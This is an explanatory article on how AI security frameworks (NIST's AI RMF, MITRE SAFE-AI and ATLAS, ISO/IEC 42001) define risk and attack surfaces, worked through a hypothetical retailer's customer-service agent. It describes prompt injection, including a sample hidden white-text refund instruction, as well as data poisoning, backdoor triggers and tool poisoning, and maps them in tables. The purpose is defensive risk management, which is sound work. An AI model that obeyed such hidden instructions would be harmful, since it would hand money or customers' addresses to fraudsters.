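# How AI security frameworks define and prioritise risks and attack surfaces

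## What risk, attack surface and resilience mean for an AI system

AI security is the protection of AI systems against people who want to mislead, misuse, copy or disable them. Much of it is ordinary computer security, because AI systems run on servers, rely on passwords and contain software bugs. Machine learning adds other weaknesses. A model learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules that a programmer wrote, so anyone who can change the data may be able to change the behaviour. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), devotes its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning to these statistical weaknesses and leaves attacks on the underlying platform to older taxonomies. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) warn in *SAFE-AI*, a guide from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, that AI systems often behave non-deterministically and that assessors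 used to conventional IT may overlook threats specific to AI.

Standards bodies, governments and companies have responded with frameworks, which are structured methods or lists that set out what an organisation should look for and do. Some frameworks start from the harm an organisation wants to avoid (risk), others from the places an attacker can reach (attack surface), and others from the assumption that some attacks will succeed (resilience).

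### The basic terms, with an example

A hypothetical online retailer has handed its customer service to an AI agent, an AI system that can take actions through tools as well as produce text. The agent reads customers' e-mail and searches a document store that holds the returns policy, product manuals and notes on earlier cases. It can issue refunds and trace parcels using a shipping tool that an outside firm runs. The agent uses a language model that the company did not train. Kressel and colleagues say training is so expensive that most organisations will run other people's models, with little or no way to determine the risks.

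A threat is a person, group or event that could cause harm, together with the way it would do so. A fraudster who plans to talk the agent into undeserved refunds is a threat. So is a software fault that sends the same refund twice, since threats need not involve malice. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can use, such as the agent's tendency to obey instructions it finds in an e-mail. An entry point is a place where a threat can reach the system, such as the agent's inbox.

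The attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something into a system, take something out or affect it. NIST's *attack surface* glossary entry has the same three elements, and places the points on the boundary of a system, one of its components or an environment. The support agent's attack surface includes its outgoing replies, which can carry other customers' data, and its refund function, though people tend to remember only the ways in. A literature review, *attack surface definitions*, sets out several competing definitions, including a plain list of technical features such as open network sockets. Counting sockets would give the support agent a tiny attack surface, even though anyone with an e-mail account can send text to its model.

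Risk is the likelihood of a harmful event combined with the severity of its consequences. A control is a technical or organisational measure that lowers risk, such as a ceiling on refunds or a rule that a clerk must approve large ones. Residual risk is what remains once controls are in place. According to Kressel and colleagues, an organisation can accept residual risk, transfer it, ignore it, or manage it by other means such as insurance and contingency planning. How much it should accept depends on its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims. Resilience is the ability to keep working during a successful attack, limit the damage and recover. The company has some resilience if it can switch the agent off within minutes and let human staff answer the mail.

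### The parts that an attacker can reach

For an agent of this kind it helps to look at six parts separately.

- Training data is the material from which developers train a model or later tune it. An attacker who can add or alter some of it can influence what the model learns.
- Model weights are the numbers that training produces. An attacker may copy them, tamper with them or use questions to draw out what they contain. Kressel and colleagues advise that once a model has changed after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must treat the model itself as sensitive. If the company tunes its model on customers' letters, the weights need the same protection as the customer database.
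- Prompts are the text that the model receives while it works, both the company's standing instructions and whatever customers write.
- Reference documents are the contents of the document store, which the agent looks up when it answers but which leave the weights unchanged.
- Tools turn text into action. A wrong sentence from a chatbot is an embarrassment, whereas a wrong call to the refund function costs money. Tools also bring text in, since the agent reads whatever the shipping firm's system returns.
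- Suppliers include the model's developer, the makers of software libraries and the shipping firm. A malicious supplier could deliver a model that already contains hostile code, and even an honest one may not know exactly what went into its training data.

Kressel and colleagues divide an AI system into four elements (environment, AI platform, AI model and AI data) and ask defenders to address every risk in at least one of them. Their "AI data" means data for training and tuning, so the support agent's document store and the outside shipping tool do not clearly fit any of the four elements. This hardly matters for a system that learns once and then classifies images, but it matters a good deal for an agent, because strangers' text comes in and money goes out through documents and tools.

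What attackers can achieve depends on which part of the system they control. NIST distinguishes three goals in attacks on predictive systems, such as image classifiers: making a system unavailable, making it produce wrong results, and extracting private information. All three also apply to the support agent, so an attacker could swamp it with messages that are slow to process, trick it into issuing a refund, or get it to reveal a stranger's address. Some attacks require only the ability to send queries and see the answers, which every customer has.

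Prompt injection, an attack that comes up throughout the field, hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system then follows them against its operator's wishes. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it reads as one run of text, with no reliable way to separate them. For example, a fraudster might e-mail a company about a late parcel and add, in white letters on a white background, that company policy now requires a full refund of the customer's last five orders. The model would read that line even though a human clerk would not see it. NIST calls this "indirect prompt injection" and separately lists direct attacks, in which users themselves type hostile prompts.

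Data poisoning is tampering with training or reference data to change how an AI system behaves. If the company tunes its model on past correspondence, a fraudster could send hundreds of letters in the hope that some end up in the training set. One kind of poisoning plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. In a public comment, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, pointed out that the trigger could be a phrase, a pattern or an invisible code, and that any of the public submissions or contractor documents that federal agencies process could carry one (FDD, 2026). The support agent's inbox is also open to outsiders. Backdoors are harder for the attacker, who has to influence both the training data and the later input. NIST uses the term data poisoning only for training data. The wider meaning, which includes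 reference documents, suits agents better but makes poisoning harder to distinguish from prompt injection. A forged returns policy in the document store is poisoning if it states a false rule, and prompt injection if it gives the agent an order.

### Expected loss

A short formula shows how the approaches differ:

Expected loss per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

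The word "attempts" fits existing security usage. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access or to compromise a system, whether or not it works. For refund fraud by e-mail, the company would multiply the number of fraudulent messages in a year by the share that obtain a refund, and then by the average cost of each refund, including the staff time to sort it out. It would repeat the calculation for each other type of attack, using that attack's own values, and add up the results.

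Reducing the attack surface mostly lowers the number of attempts and their chance of success. If the agent no longer opens attachments, instructions hidden in them never reach the model. Resilience mostly lowers the loss per success. A daily ceiling on refunds and an alarm when refunds jump keep an attacker from emptying the account, even though they don't stop a cleverly written e-mail from fooling the agent. A risk-based approach weighs all three factors against cost. Under this approach, a control is worth having if it cuts the expected yearly loss by more than it costs per year, and the company may reasonably accept a problem that causes only small losses.

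Reducing the attack surface can also limit the damage from an attack. If the company takes away the agent's power to issue refunds, a hostile e-mail can still fool the model as easily as before, but it does less damage. A university course's *Glossary* has a useful separate term, "impact surface", for all the actions that an attacker can ultimately cause. Recovery can also lower the chance that the next attack succeeds, if the team studies a successful fraud and repairs the weakness.

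Planning for successful attacks is worthwhile because controls can reduce the chance of success, but nobody knows how to reduce it to zero. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions. NIST reports no comparable proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and says people adopted many existing defences because they appear to work. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems (NIST, 2026). Such results are a good reason to have a recovery plan, but they do not help estimate how often a fraudulent e-mail will deceive the support agent.

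The formula also has two weaknesses. Its factors depend on one another, since fraudsters who find a trick that works will send more e-mails. It also produces an average, which hides extremes. A thousand frauds of $10 every year and a single loss of $100,000 every ten years both average $10,000 a year, but only the large loss might bankrupt a small firm. Organisations have to settle such cases according to their risk tolerance, and NIST calls the acceptable level of risk "highly contextual".

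### Whose loss counts

"Loss per success" does not specify who bears the loss, but in security work it is usually the organisation. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, places technology risk in the context of an enterprise's mission and business objectives. Kressel and colleagues write for defenders of "enterprise assets" and exclude fairness, equity, explainability and reliability as not directly related to security.

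AI governance frameworks, which cover the responsible use of AI in general, include harm to other people among the risks they consider. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide, lists fairness and privacy alongside security as characteristics of a trustworthy system. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

A risk's ranking can change a lot depending on whose losses are counted. Suppose an attacker gets the support agent to disclose the home address of a woman who is hiding from a violent former partner. The company may lose a customer and pay a fine, but the woman may be in physical danger. A risk register that records only the company's losses will rank this below a run of refund fraud.

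A security calculation based on attempted attacks leaves out some harms. If the agent turns down valid complaints from customers who write poor English, there are no attempted attacks, so the calculated expected loss is zero even though the customers lose money. Kressel and colleagues acknowledge accidental threats with similar consequences to attacks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) bulletin likewise lists harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions alongside cyberattacks among the things incident managers must handle. To cover such cases, the company has to count all harmful events instead of attempted attacks.

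### Types of framework

Frameworks with similar names can be different kinds of document. NIST has an AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and an older Risk Management Framework, a seven-step procedure that US federal agencies generally follow for all their information systems. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), still a preliminary draft, organises AI guidance by the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. MITRE ATLAS is a public collection of attack techniques against AI systems, and NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls.

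| Type | What an organisation gets from it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management process | Steps, roles and outcomes for handling risk | AI RMF; Risk Management Framework; Cybersecurity AI Profile |
| Attack catalogue | A structured list of known ways to attack AI systems | MITRE ATLAS; NIST's taxonomy of attacks |
| Control list | Measures to choose from | NIST SP 800-53 |
| Law | Duties that authorities can enforce | EU AI Act |

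The types complement one another more than they compete. A company that knows every technique in ATLAS still needs a process for deciding which ones to prioritise, and that process needs a list of threats to work from. In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel and colleagues combine several types by matching threats from ATLAS to controls from SP 800-53 and fitting the result into three steps of the Risk Management Framework.

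### Why US documents say "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the White House argues the new term better captures the technology's promise and advancing capabilities.

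In the order, SI covers whatever US law already defines as AI, namely a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. The term implies no level of ability, so it includes a spam filter, whereas the technology industry typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond the human. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, reprints the legal definition with "artificial" changed to "super".

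The law firm Wiley (2026) says in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old wording. It warns that federal language may drift away from international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes. The legal definition could also change. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one for Congress.

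NIST's publications currently use both "AI" and "super intelligence" (SI). Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), retitled in September 2026, still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), the draft successor to NIST's 2025 attack taxonomy, refers to the security of "SI systems" where the earlier edition had "AI systems". The draft concentrates on attacks against agents, so it applies directly to a system like the support agent, but a security team that searches federal publications only for "AI" could miss it. NIST (2026) is taking comments on the draft until 18 December.

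## How organisations govern, map, measure and manage AI risk

The retailer has to decide which of the support agent's possible failures to address first, who pays for the work, and when the agent is safe enough to use. The AI RMF is a procedure for making these decisions, divided into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Because it is voluntary, an organisation may adopt all or only parts of it.

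### Risk and security in the AI RMF

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) again defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Those consequences can be good or bad, so the retailer should also record what it gains from the agent, such as faster replies. The framework counts harm to individuals, communities and the environment as well as to the organisation, so the danger to the woman in hiding belongs in the assessment.

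NIST expects trustworthy AI to have seven characteristics: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness. A secure system keeps information confidential, intact and available by preventing unauthorised access and use. A resilient system, which NIST counts as a part of security, withstands unexpected events or at least fails gradually and safely. NIST also warns that a highly secure but unfair system is undesirable. For example, if the retailer's agent rejected every e-mail in clumsy English, it would block some fraudsters but also many honest customers.

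NIST's *AI RMF Core* divides the four functions into 72 subcategories, each briefly describing a result. Only one, MEASURE 2.7, mentions security. Under it, an organisation evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience "as identified in the map function", so a weakness missed during mapping may never be tested. An organisation could also satisfy the wording by documenting a serious weakness without fixing it, such as an agent that follows malicious instructions in e-mails. MEASURE 2.6, which covers safety, is stricter because the organisation must demonstrate that the system is safe and that its residual risk does not exceed the risk tolerance.

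NIST does not set a risk tolerance. It tells organisations to follow existing laws and sector rules, and to define a reasonable tolerance where there are no such laws or rules. It acknowledges that a risk management framework may not be ready for use where people cannot yet agree on a tolerance. However, if severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk.

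The framework also contains no list of attacks. Its passage on security mentions data poisoning, the theft of models and training data, and adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model err), but not prompt injection. NIST partly filled the gap in July 2024 with a companion profile for generative AI. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the profile covers twelve risk areas and proposes more than two hundred actions. One of the twelve areas is information security, where NIST describes prompt injection.

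### Govern

The Govern function starts from the laws that apply to the company, its general attitude to risk, its supplier contracts and a list of the AI systems it runs. Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk and assign roles in writing to the people below them. This produces a policy, an inventory of AI systems and a record of who is accountable for each one.

The retailer names its head of customer service as the agent's owner. That is a sensible choice, since the same person runs the team that would have to answer the mail if the agent stopped. It is also an awkward one, because the customer service budget benefits from every hour of work the agent saves. The company therefore lets the head of security suspend the agent without the owner's consent, and asks the finance director to set the risk tolerance. The finance director writes down two limits:

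- Refund fraud through the agent may cost up to $2,000 a year.
- The agent must not give one customer's address to another.

The company can make the second limit workable by restricting the agent's access so that it cannot look up addresses. No amount of testing can show that a language model will never do something, and NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can waste scarce resources.

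Govern fails when an AI system's owner has no real authority, because someone who can neither spend money nor switch the system off will approve whatever they are given. NIST says that using the framework will not by itself create accountability or the right incentives, which depend on commitment from senior management. The inventory of AI systems can also be incomplete. If a supplier adds an AI assistant to a retailer's accounting software in a routine update, nobody at the retailer adds it to the inventory, because nobody there bought an AI system.

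Govern also covers suppliers. NIST expects organisations to have a contingency plan for failures in high-risk third-party data or AI systems. The retailer, for example, could have a rota of clerks who take over the inbox when the model's developer has an outage.

### Map

A team from customer service, security, legal and engineering maps the agent by recording its purpose, its users, the laws that apply, the limits of its knowledge, how people supervise it and which components come from other firms. NIST also recommends consulting people outside the team, including those the system may affect. The team records the likelihood and magnitude of each possible impact, using past experience, public incident reports and feedback.

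These notes should be good enough for a first decision on whether to go ahead. The retailer's team may find that most of the mail asks where a parcel is, and that the agent would save nearly as much work if it could not issue refunds. The refund function is easiest to drop at this stage. If the company keeps it because customers who wait a week for their money tend to shop elsewhere, it records that reason in the document so that the agent's next reviewer can challenge it.

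Mapping is difficult partly because nobody sees the whole system. The model's developer doesn't know that the retailer lets the model issue refunds, and the retailer doesn't know exactly what the developer trained it on. NIST observes that the people in charge of one part often can't see or control the others. A map can also go out of date even if the retailer changes nothing. For example, if the shipping firm adds a free-text delivery note to its tracking results, whoever fills in that note can now send text to the agent's model.

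Another difficulty is that the framework starts from impacts. A team will easily list an undeserved refund as a harm, but it may never think of text hidden in white letters on a white background. To work out how someone could cause the harm, the team needs an attack catalogue such as MITRE ATLAS, or someone who has attacked such systems before.

### Measure

Measurement begins with the most serious risks identified during mapping. NIST wants regular assessments to involve outside assessors or internal experts who did not build the system, with testing before launch and during use. The work yields a report with the test conditions, the results and their uncertainty. It should also list the risks that the organisation did not or could not measure. This list is easy to skip but worth insisting on, because people tend to read a missing measurement as no risk. NIST points out that the inability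 to measure a risk properly does not mean that the risk is high or low.

At the retailer, two engineers from another department send hostile test messages to a copy of the agent and count how many succeed. They need a baseline to interpret the count. NIST recommends a human baseline for systems that replace human work, but acknowledges that one is hard to establish because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. If fraudsters talk the company's clerks into a refund 3% of the time and the test messages succeed 4% of the time, the agent could still be a much greater risk than the clerks. It may accept the same odd letter five hundred times in one night, while a clerk who has seen it twice will probably ask a colleague about it.

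NIST also acknowledges that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, that people can oversimplify or game existing measures, and that laboratory results may differ from what happens in use. The developer of a model may also use different measures from the company that deploys it. A developer's figure for resistance to prompt injection is of limited use to the retailer if the developer tested the model without a refund tool. The retailer's own figure also becomes much less useful when the developer replaces the model with a new version.

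### Manage

NIST has managers rank the identified risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, then choose a response to each of the most important ones. The retailer can mitigate refund fraud by having a clerk approve larger refunds, or transfer part of the loss to an insurer. It can avoid a risk by taking a function or data source away from the agent, or it can accept the risk. NIST also tells organisations to consider alternatives that don't use AI. A web page where customers track parcels by order number would remove much of the agent's work and the risks that come with it.

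The resulting documents are a treatment plan, a plan for monitoring and incidents, and a statement of residual risk. NIST asks organisations to give someone the means and the responsibility to switch the system off if it behaves in ways its owner did not intend, and to document residual risk for its users. The retailer might tell customers that an AI system reads their mail and can make mistakes, and explain how to reach a human.

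The introductory chapters of NIST's framework define residual risk as the risk that remains after treatment, but MANAGE 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". The first definition is safer to use. Someone who reads the second literally could leave out refund fraud because the company has mitigated it, even though some fraud will still get through.

Risk acceptance is the part of the Manage function that most easily becomes a formality. The finance director can accept a loss of $1,200 on the company's behalf, but it is much harder to see how anyone there could accept a danger to a customer who doesn't know about it. Acceptances also tend to remain in force after the reasons for them no longer apply, so it makes sense to give each one an expiry date and to cancel it when the model, tools or data change.

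Incidents also expose the weakness of several firms sharing one system. When the agent starts issuing strange refunds, the cause may lie with the retailer, the model's developer or the shipping firm. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and its list of future work includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. If the retailer wants the developer to hand over logs within a day, the contract should say so.

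### From a test result to the board

A risk register is a list of risks with an owner, an estimate and a response for each. Engineers usually use it to report findings to the people who control the money. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) gives NIST's guidance on the first entries. The February draft of that report (NIST, 2025) explained that recording the likelihood and impact of threat events makes it easier to set priorities later and to communicate them.

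Two entries for the support agent could look like this. All figures are invented.

| | Refund fraud through hidden instructions | Disclosure of another customer's address |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | 12 of 300 test e-mails obtained a refund (4%) | 3 of 300 obtained an address (1%) |
| Estimated harm | 1,000 attempts a year × 4% × $90 = $3,600 | Possible physical injury, with no money value |
| Tolerance | $2,000 a year | None |
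| Response | Mitigate: a clerk approves refunds above $30 | Avoid: the agent loses access to the address database |
| Residual risk | 1,000 × 4% × $30 = $1,200 a year | Addresses in old case notes |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of customer service |

The entry for fraud now meets its tolerance, but only if fraudsters do not react. If they respond to the $30 limit by sending three times as many small claims, the expected loss returns to $3,600. The entry for addresses does not meet its tolerance. The team closed the obvious route, but the document store also holds notes on earlier cases, and some of them contain addresses. Until someone removes the addresses from those notes, the company has to block the agent's access to them or acknowledge that it is breaking its own rule.

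Neither entry would interest a board of directors in this form. Witte's October 2026 NIST draft on technology risk in the enterprise describes how registers from individual systems and departments feed an enterprise risk profile, a short overview of the most important risks for senior leaders. The 2023 edition, by Witte and eight co-authors, describes the steps in between as aggregation and normalisation. Aggregation combines related entries. If the retailer also has an AI tool that reads invoices and another that reads job applications, both on the same developer's model, three modest risks in three departments become one larger risk, since a single trick might work on all of them. Normalisation puts the entries on a common scale, because "high" may mean $5,000 to customer service and $5 million to the treasury.

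According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), which announces the new draft, technology risks should be described in common financial, mission-related and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with all other risks. The draft covers AI, which it calls "super intelligence", alongside cybersecurity, privacy, the supply chain and other fields. This helps bring AI risks to executives' attention but makes them harder to record. For example, if an address is disclosed through an outside model, the disclosure is a cybersecurity, privacy, supply chain and AI risk at once, so four departments might each record it, or none might because each expects another to do so.

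Once the board receives the profile, it can change budgets, priorities and the risk tolerance. Under the 2023 edition, directors also review whether limits are too strict. The retailer's board could pay for a second system that checks refunds, or raise the $30 limit because honest customers are complaining about delays. The new draft, open for comment until 7 December 2026, adds material on risk culture and on how much risk an enterprise can bear, and recognises several ways to quantify risk.

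Risk reports lose detail as they move up to the board. A board that reads "AI in customer contact: medium" cannot tell whether an attack needs months of preparation or one e-mail. The 2023 edition lists informal analysis, missing standard measures and the gap between technical output and enterprise input among the shortcomings of common practice. A link from the profile to the original test result takes almost no effort to add and lets a sceptical director ask to see that result.

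### ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 and certificates

There is no official certification for the AI RMF. Companies that want to be certified usually turn to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and routines for AI.

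To get a certificate, the retailer would first define the scope of its management system, meaning the activities and systems it covers. It would assess the risks and the possible effects on people, and choose controls. It would then compare these with the 38 controls in an annex to the standard and, in a document called the statement of applicability, justify each one it includes or leaves out. After internal audits and a management review, an outside auditor would examine the documents and check on site whether staff follow them. Certificates normally run for three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

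ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk and contains no requirements that an organisation could be certified against. It adapts ISO 31000, the general ISO standard for risk management, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The retailer could use ISO/IEC 23894 to work out how to do the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Neither standard conflicts with NIST's AI RMF, which takes its definition of risk partly from ISO 31000. A company that has done the work for one of the three can reuse much of it for another.

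A certificate is reasonable evidence that, within its scope, the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assesses its risks and follows up on problems. It is much weaker evidence that an attacker can't get in, because the auditor checks a management system and does not normally attack the AI. The organisation also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and chooses the scope, which may leave out the system a customer cares about.

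If the developer of the support agent's model holds a certificate, that certificate covers how the developer runs its own business. It does not cover the retailer's instructions to the model, the document store or the refund function, which are the parts a fraudster would use. When buying a model, the retailer should ask for the scope and the statement of applicability as well as the certificate, and then test the finished agent itself.

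Organisations can also have a legal reason to follow such documents. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that Colorado's original AI Act recognised both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, an argument that can free a defendant from liability. Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026. Where a law offers such protection, a company has a reason to complete the required documentation even if doing so does not make its agent harder to fool.

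### Completing the process with an agent that is still open to attack

The retailer could do everything described so far and still run an agent that gives money to strangers. The agent has an owner, a map, a test report and a signed acceptance, but 4% of hostile e-mails still work. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) goes further, arguing that an organisation can comply fully with the AI RMF and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid, because the framework produces plans but never a licence.

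This criticism is only partly fair, because NIST does call for a decision on whether to proceed, once after Map and again under MANAGE 1.1. But it sets no common threshold and gives no outside body the power to refuse permission. Each organisation judges its own case by its own risk tolerance, so two hospitals could get the same test results for the same system and reach opposite decisions.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) makes a more technical complaint. It describes the AI RMF as centred on governance, and NIST's separate taxonomy of attacks as detailed on threats but weaker on putting that knowledge into practice. It argues that even together, the two fail to keep up with new attacks. Cisco sells security products and was presenting its own framework, so it had an interest in finding a gap. The text of the AI RMF does support the criticism of that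 framework, though. One of its 72 subcategories names security, and it calls for an evaluation without setting a standard to pass.

Defenders of the process can answer that knowing about attacks does not fix anything either. A second retailer might hire excellent testers but have no owner for its agent. The testers find that hidden text triggers refunds and report this to the engineers. The engineers say that customer service asked for the refund function, customer service says that security is a technical matter, and the finance department has never heard of the agent. Six months later, the flaw is still there. At the first retailer, one named person has to act on the finding, $3,600 exceeds the tolerance, and the board can pay for a fix.

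That answer holds only if the process changes what the organisation does. One test is to ask for the last three findings about an AI system and what changed because of them. The process works if the agent lost a permission, a launch slipped or a budget grew, but the objection applies in full if each finding only added an entry to the register. Even a process that leads to changes depends on what the team knows about attacks, which they have to learn from sources other than the AI RMF. NIST is drafting a separate profile for the cybersecurity of AI.

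### The revision of the AI RMF

By mid-2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page carried a notice that version 1.0 was under revision. NIST had planned a formal review no later than 2028. A note above the framework's *Executive Summary* points to one reason for the revision, which is that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This will probably affect the subcategories on team composition, and perhaps the one on environmental impact. The instruction does not affect MEASURE 2.7. The notices give no date for the new version and no plans for its treatment of security.

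Version 1.0 remains the one to use until a new version appears. Companies that cite subcategory numbers in their policies should also cite the version, since the numbers may change.

The most concrete addition of 2026 is a profile for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, announced on 7 April in the two-page concept note *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026). A profile adapts the general framework to one kind of use. This one is meant to help operators choose risk management practices and pass their requirements on to developers and suppliers. Examples in the note include plant monitoring hardened against hostile input and AI agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested limits.

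Sheh and Stanley give security more weight than version 1.0 does. They stress a greater need for robustness against attackers at every stage of a system's life, and they want systems to fail safely. They also list deterministic behaviour, where the same input always produces the same result, among the sector's strict requirements. Language models are often not deterministic, so operators may have to limit them to giving advice and leave the valves and switches to conventional controllers. The note contains no controls or thresholds yet. NIST's *Concept Note* page invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will comment on the work, and Sheh and Stanley ask them, among other things, which existing security policies need reinterpreting to make sense for AI.

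## How attack surfaces are mapped and attacks catalogued

The AI RMF leaves the retailer to work out how a fraudster could get an undeserved refund. The team has to find where outsiders can reach the agent, then look up what attackers do at such points. Both steps come from ordinary software security and are older than today's language models.

### Counting opportunities instead of bugs

In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (2003), Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing the security of two programs by counting opportunities for attack. An open network connection counts as an opportunity whether or not anyone has found a bug behind it. Counting bugs in the code or published vulnerability reports is a simple alternative, but those counts depend heavily on how hard people have looked.

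"Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces" describes a system's attack surface along three dimensions: targets and enablers (what the attacker is after and the parts that help reach it), channels and protocols, and access rights. The measure is relative, so a software maker can use it to check whether version 2 exposes more than version 1, but not to certify either version as secure.

Manadhata and Wing later turned the idea into a formal metric. In their model an attack uses three kinds of resource. Channels, such as network sockets, connect the attacker to the system. Methods are the functions that the attacker can call. Data items are whatever the attacker sends in or gets out, such as a line of text typed into a form. The attack surface consists of the resources that an attacker can use to cause damage, and each one gets a weight:

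Weight = damage potential ÷ attacker's effort

Nobody can observe damage potential or effort directly, so both have to come from properties that an engineer can look up. For a method, damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, and effort on the access rights a caller needs. A method that runs with full administrator rights therefore weighs more than one with ordinary rights. For a channel, damage potential depends on its protocol, and for a data item on its type, with access rights again standing in for effort. The result is three totals:

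Attack surface = (total weight of methods, total weight of channels, total weight of data items)

Keeping the totals separate avoids having to decide how many sockets count as much as one function. It also leaves a comparison undecided when one system has the larger total for methods and the other has the larger total for channels.

Say the retailer scores damage potential from 1 to 6, and effort from 1 (anyone with an e-mail account) to 4 (someone with a staff password). Dividing damage by effort gives 6 ÷ 1 = 6 for issuing a refund, 1 ÷ 1 = 1 for tracking a parcel and 4 ÷ 4 = 1 for editing the returns policy, so the total for methods is 8. If the company lets only logged-in customers ask for refunds, the effort rises to 2, the figure for refunds falls to 3 and the total falls to 5. The change clearly helps, but the scores are rough ranks and the calculation doesn't count attempts, so fraud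 won't necessarily fall by three-eighths.

Effort is harder to score for an agent than for the network servers on which researchers first tried the metric. The agent reads mail from anyone, and a fraudster needs only a message that gets it to issue a refund, so the effort is closer to 1. An engineer who goes by the system settings might score it at 4, because the refund function accepts calls only from the agent, which has its own password.

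### Mapping the support agent

Software teams often map an attack surface with a data-flow diagram. It shows people and outside systems, the programs that process data, the places where data is stored, and arrows for data moving between them. The retailer's team draws one for the agent's original design, when it still had access to the address database.

The obvious arrows show e-mail going from customers to the inbox and then to the model, which searches the document store and reads the results. They also show the model sending parcel numbers to the shipping firm's tool and receiving tracking results. The model can query the address database, call the refund function and send replies. The slower arrows are easy to forget: the developer delivers new versions of the model, clerks add a note on each closed case to the document store, and the company plans to tune the model on past correspondence.

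Next, the team marks the arrows that cross a trust boundary, where data passes between people or systems that the company trusts to different degrees. E-mail from the public crosses one, and so do tracking results from the shipping firm. A note on a closed case can cross one too, even though a clerk writes it in the company's own software, because clerks often paste in the customer's words. The team therefore has to trace each text back to whoever wrote it, who may not be the person who saved it.

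The team records each crossing into the system as an entry point and each crossing out as an exit point. For each point, it notes who can use it and what an attacker might gain, then lists known attacks from MITRE ATLAS and NIST's 2025 taxonomy. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of prompt injection, lists many of the current ATLAS names for attacks on agents.

| Point | Who can use it | Attack in ATLAS | Entry in NIST's 2025 index | Possible result |
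|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer e-mail | Anyone | LLM Prompt Injection | Indirect Prompt Injection | Undeserved refund |
| E-mail with endless tasks | Anyone | Agentic Resource Consumption | Prompt Injection | Honest customers wait |
| Delivery note in tracking results | Shipping staff, perhaps recipients | LLM Prompt Injection | Indirect Prompt Injection | Undeserved refund |
| The shipping tool itself | Shipping firm, or an intruder there | AI Agent Tool Poisoning | No entry of its own | Hostile text in every parcel query |
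| Notes on earlier cases | Customers, through clerks who paste in their words | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Indirect Prompt Injection | An attack that takes effect weeks later |
| Returns policy and manuals | Staff and manufacturers | LLM Prompt Injection | Indirect Prompt Injection | Refunds against the real rules |
| Past letters used for tuning | Anyone who has written | Poison Training Data | Data Poisoning | A model that favours the fraudster |
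| New versions of the model | Developer, or an intruder there | AI Supply Chain Compromise | Model Poisoning | A hidden backdoor |
| Replies (exit) | Whoever sent the e-mail | LLM Response Rendering | Leaking information from user interactions | An address leaves inside a link |
| Refund function and address database (exit) | The agent, on an attacker's behalf | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Compromising connected resources | Money or addresses leave |

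Some of the matches are loose. Exfiltration means stealing data, so the ATLAS technique in the last row fits a stolen address better than a refund. A customer who writes to the agent is arguably one of its users, so another team could file the same hostile e-mail under NIST's direct prompt injection. Such disagreements do little harm inside one company, but they cause trouble when two companies compare figures for "indirect prompt injection" that cover different things.

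### MITRE ATLAS

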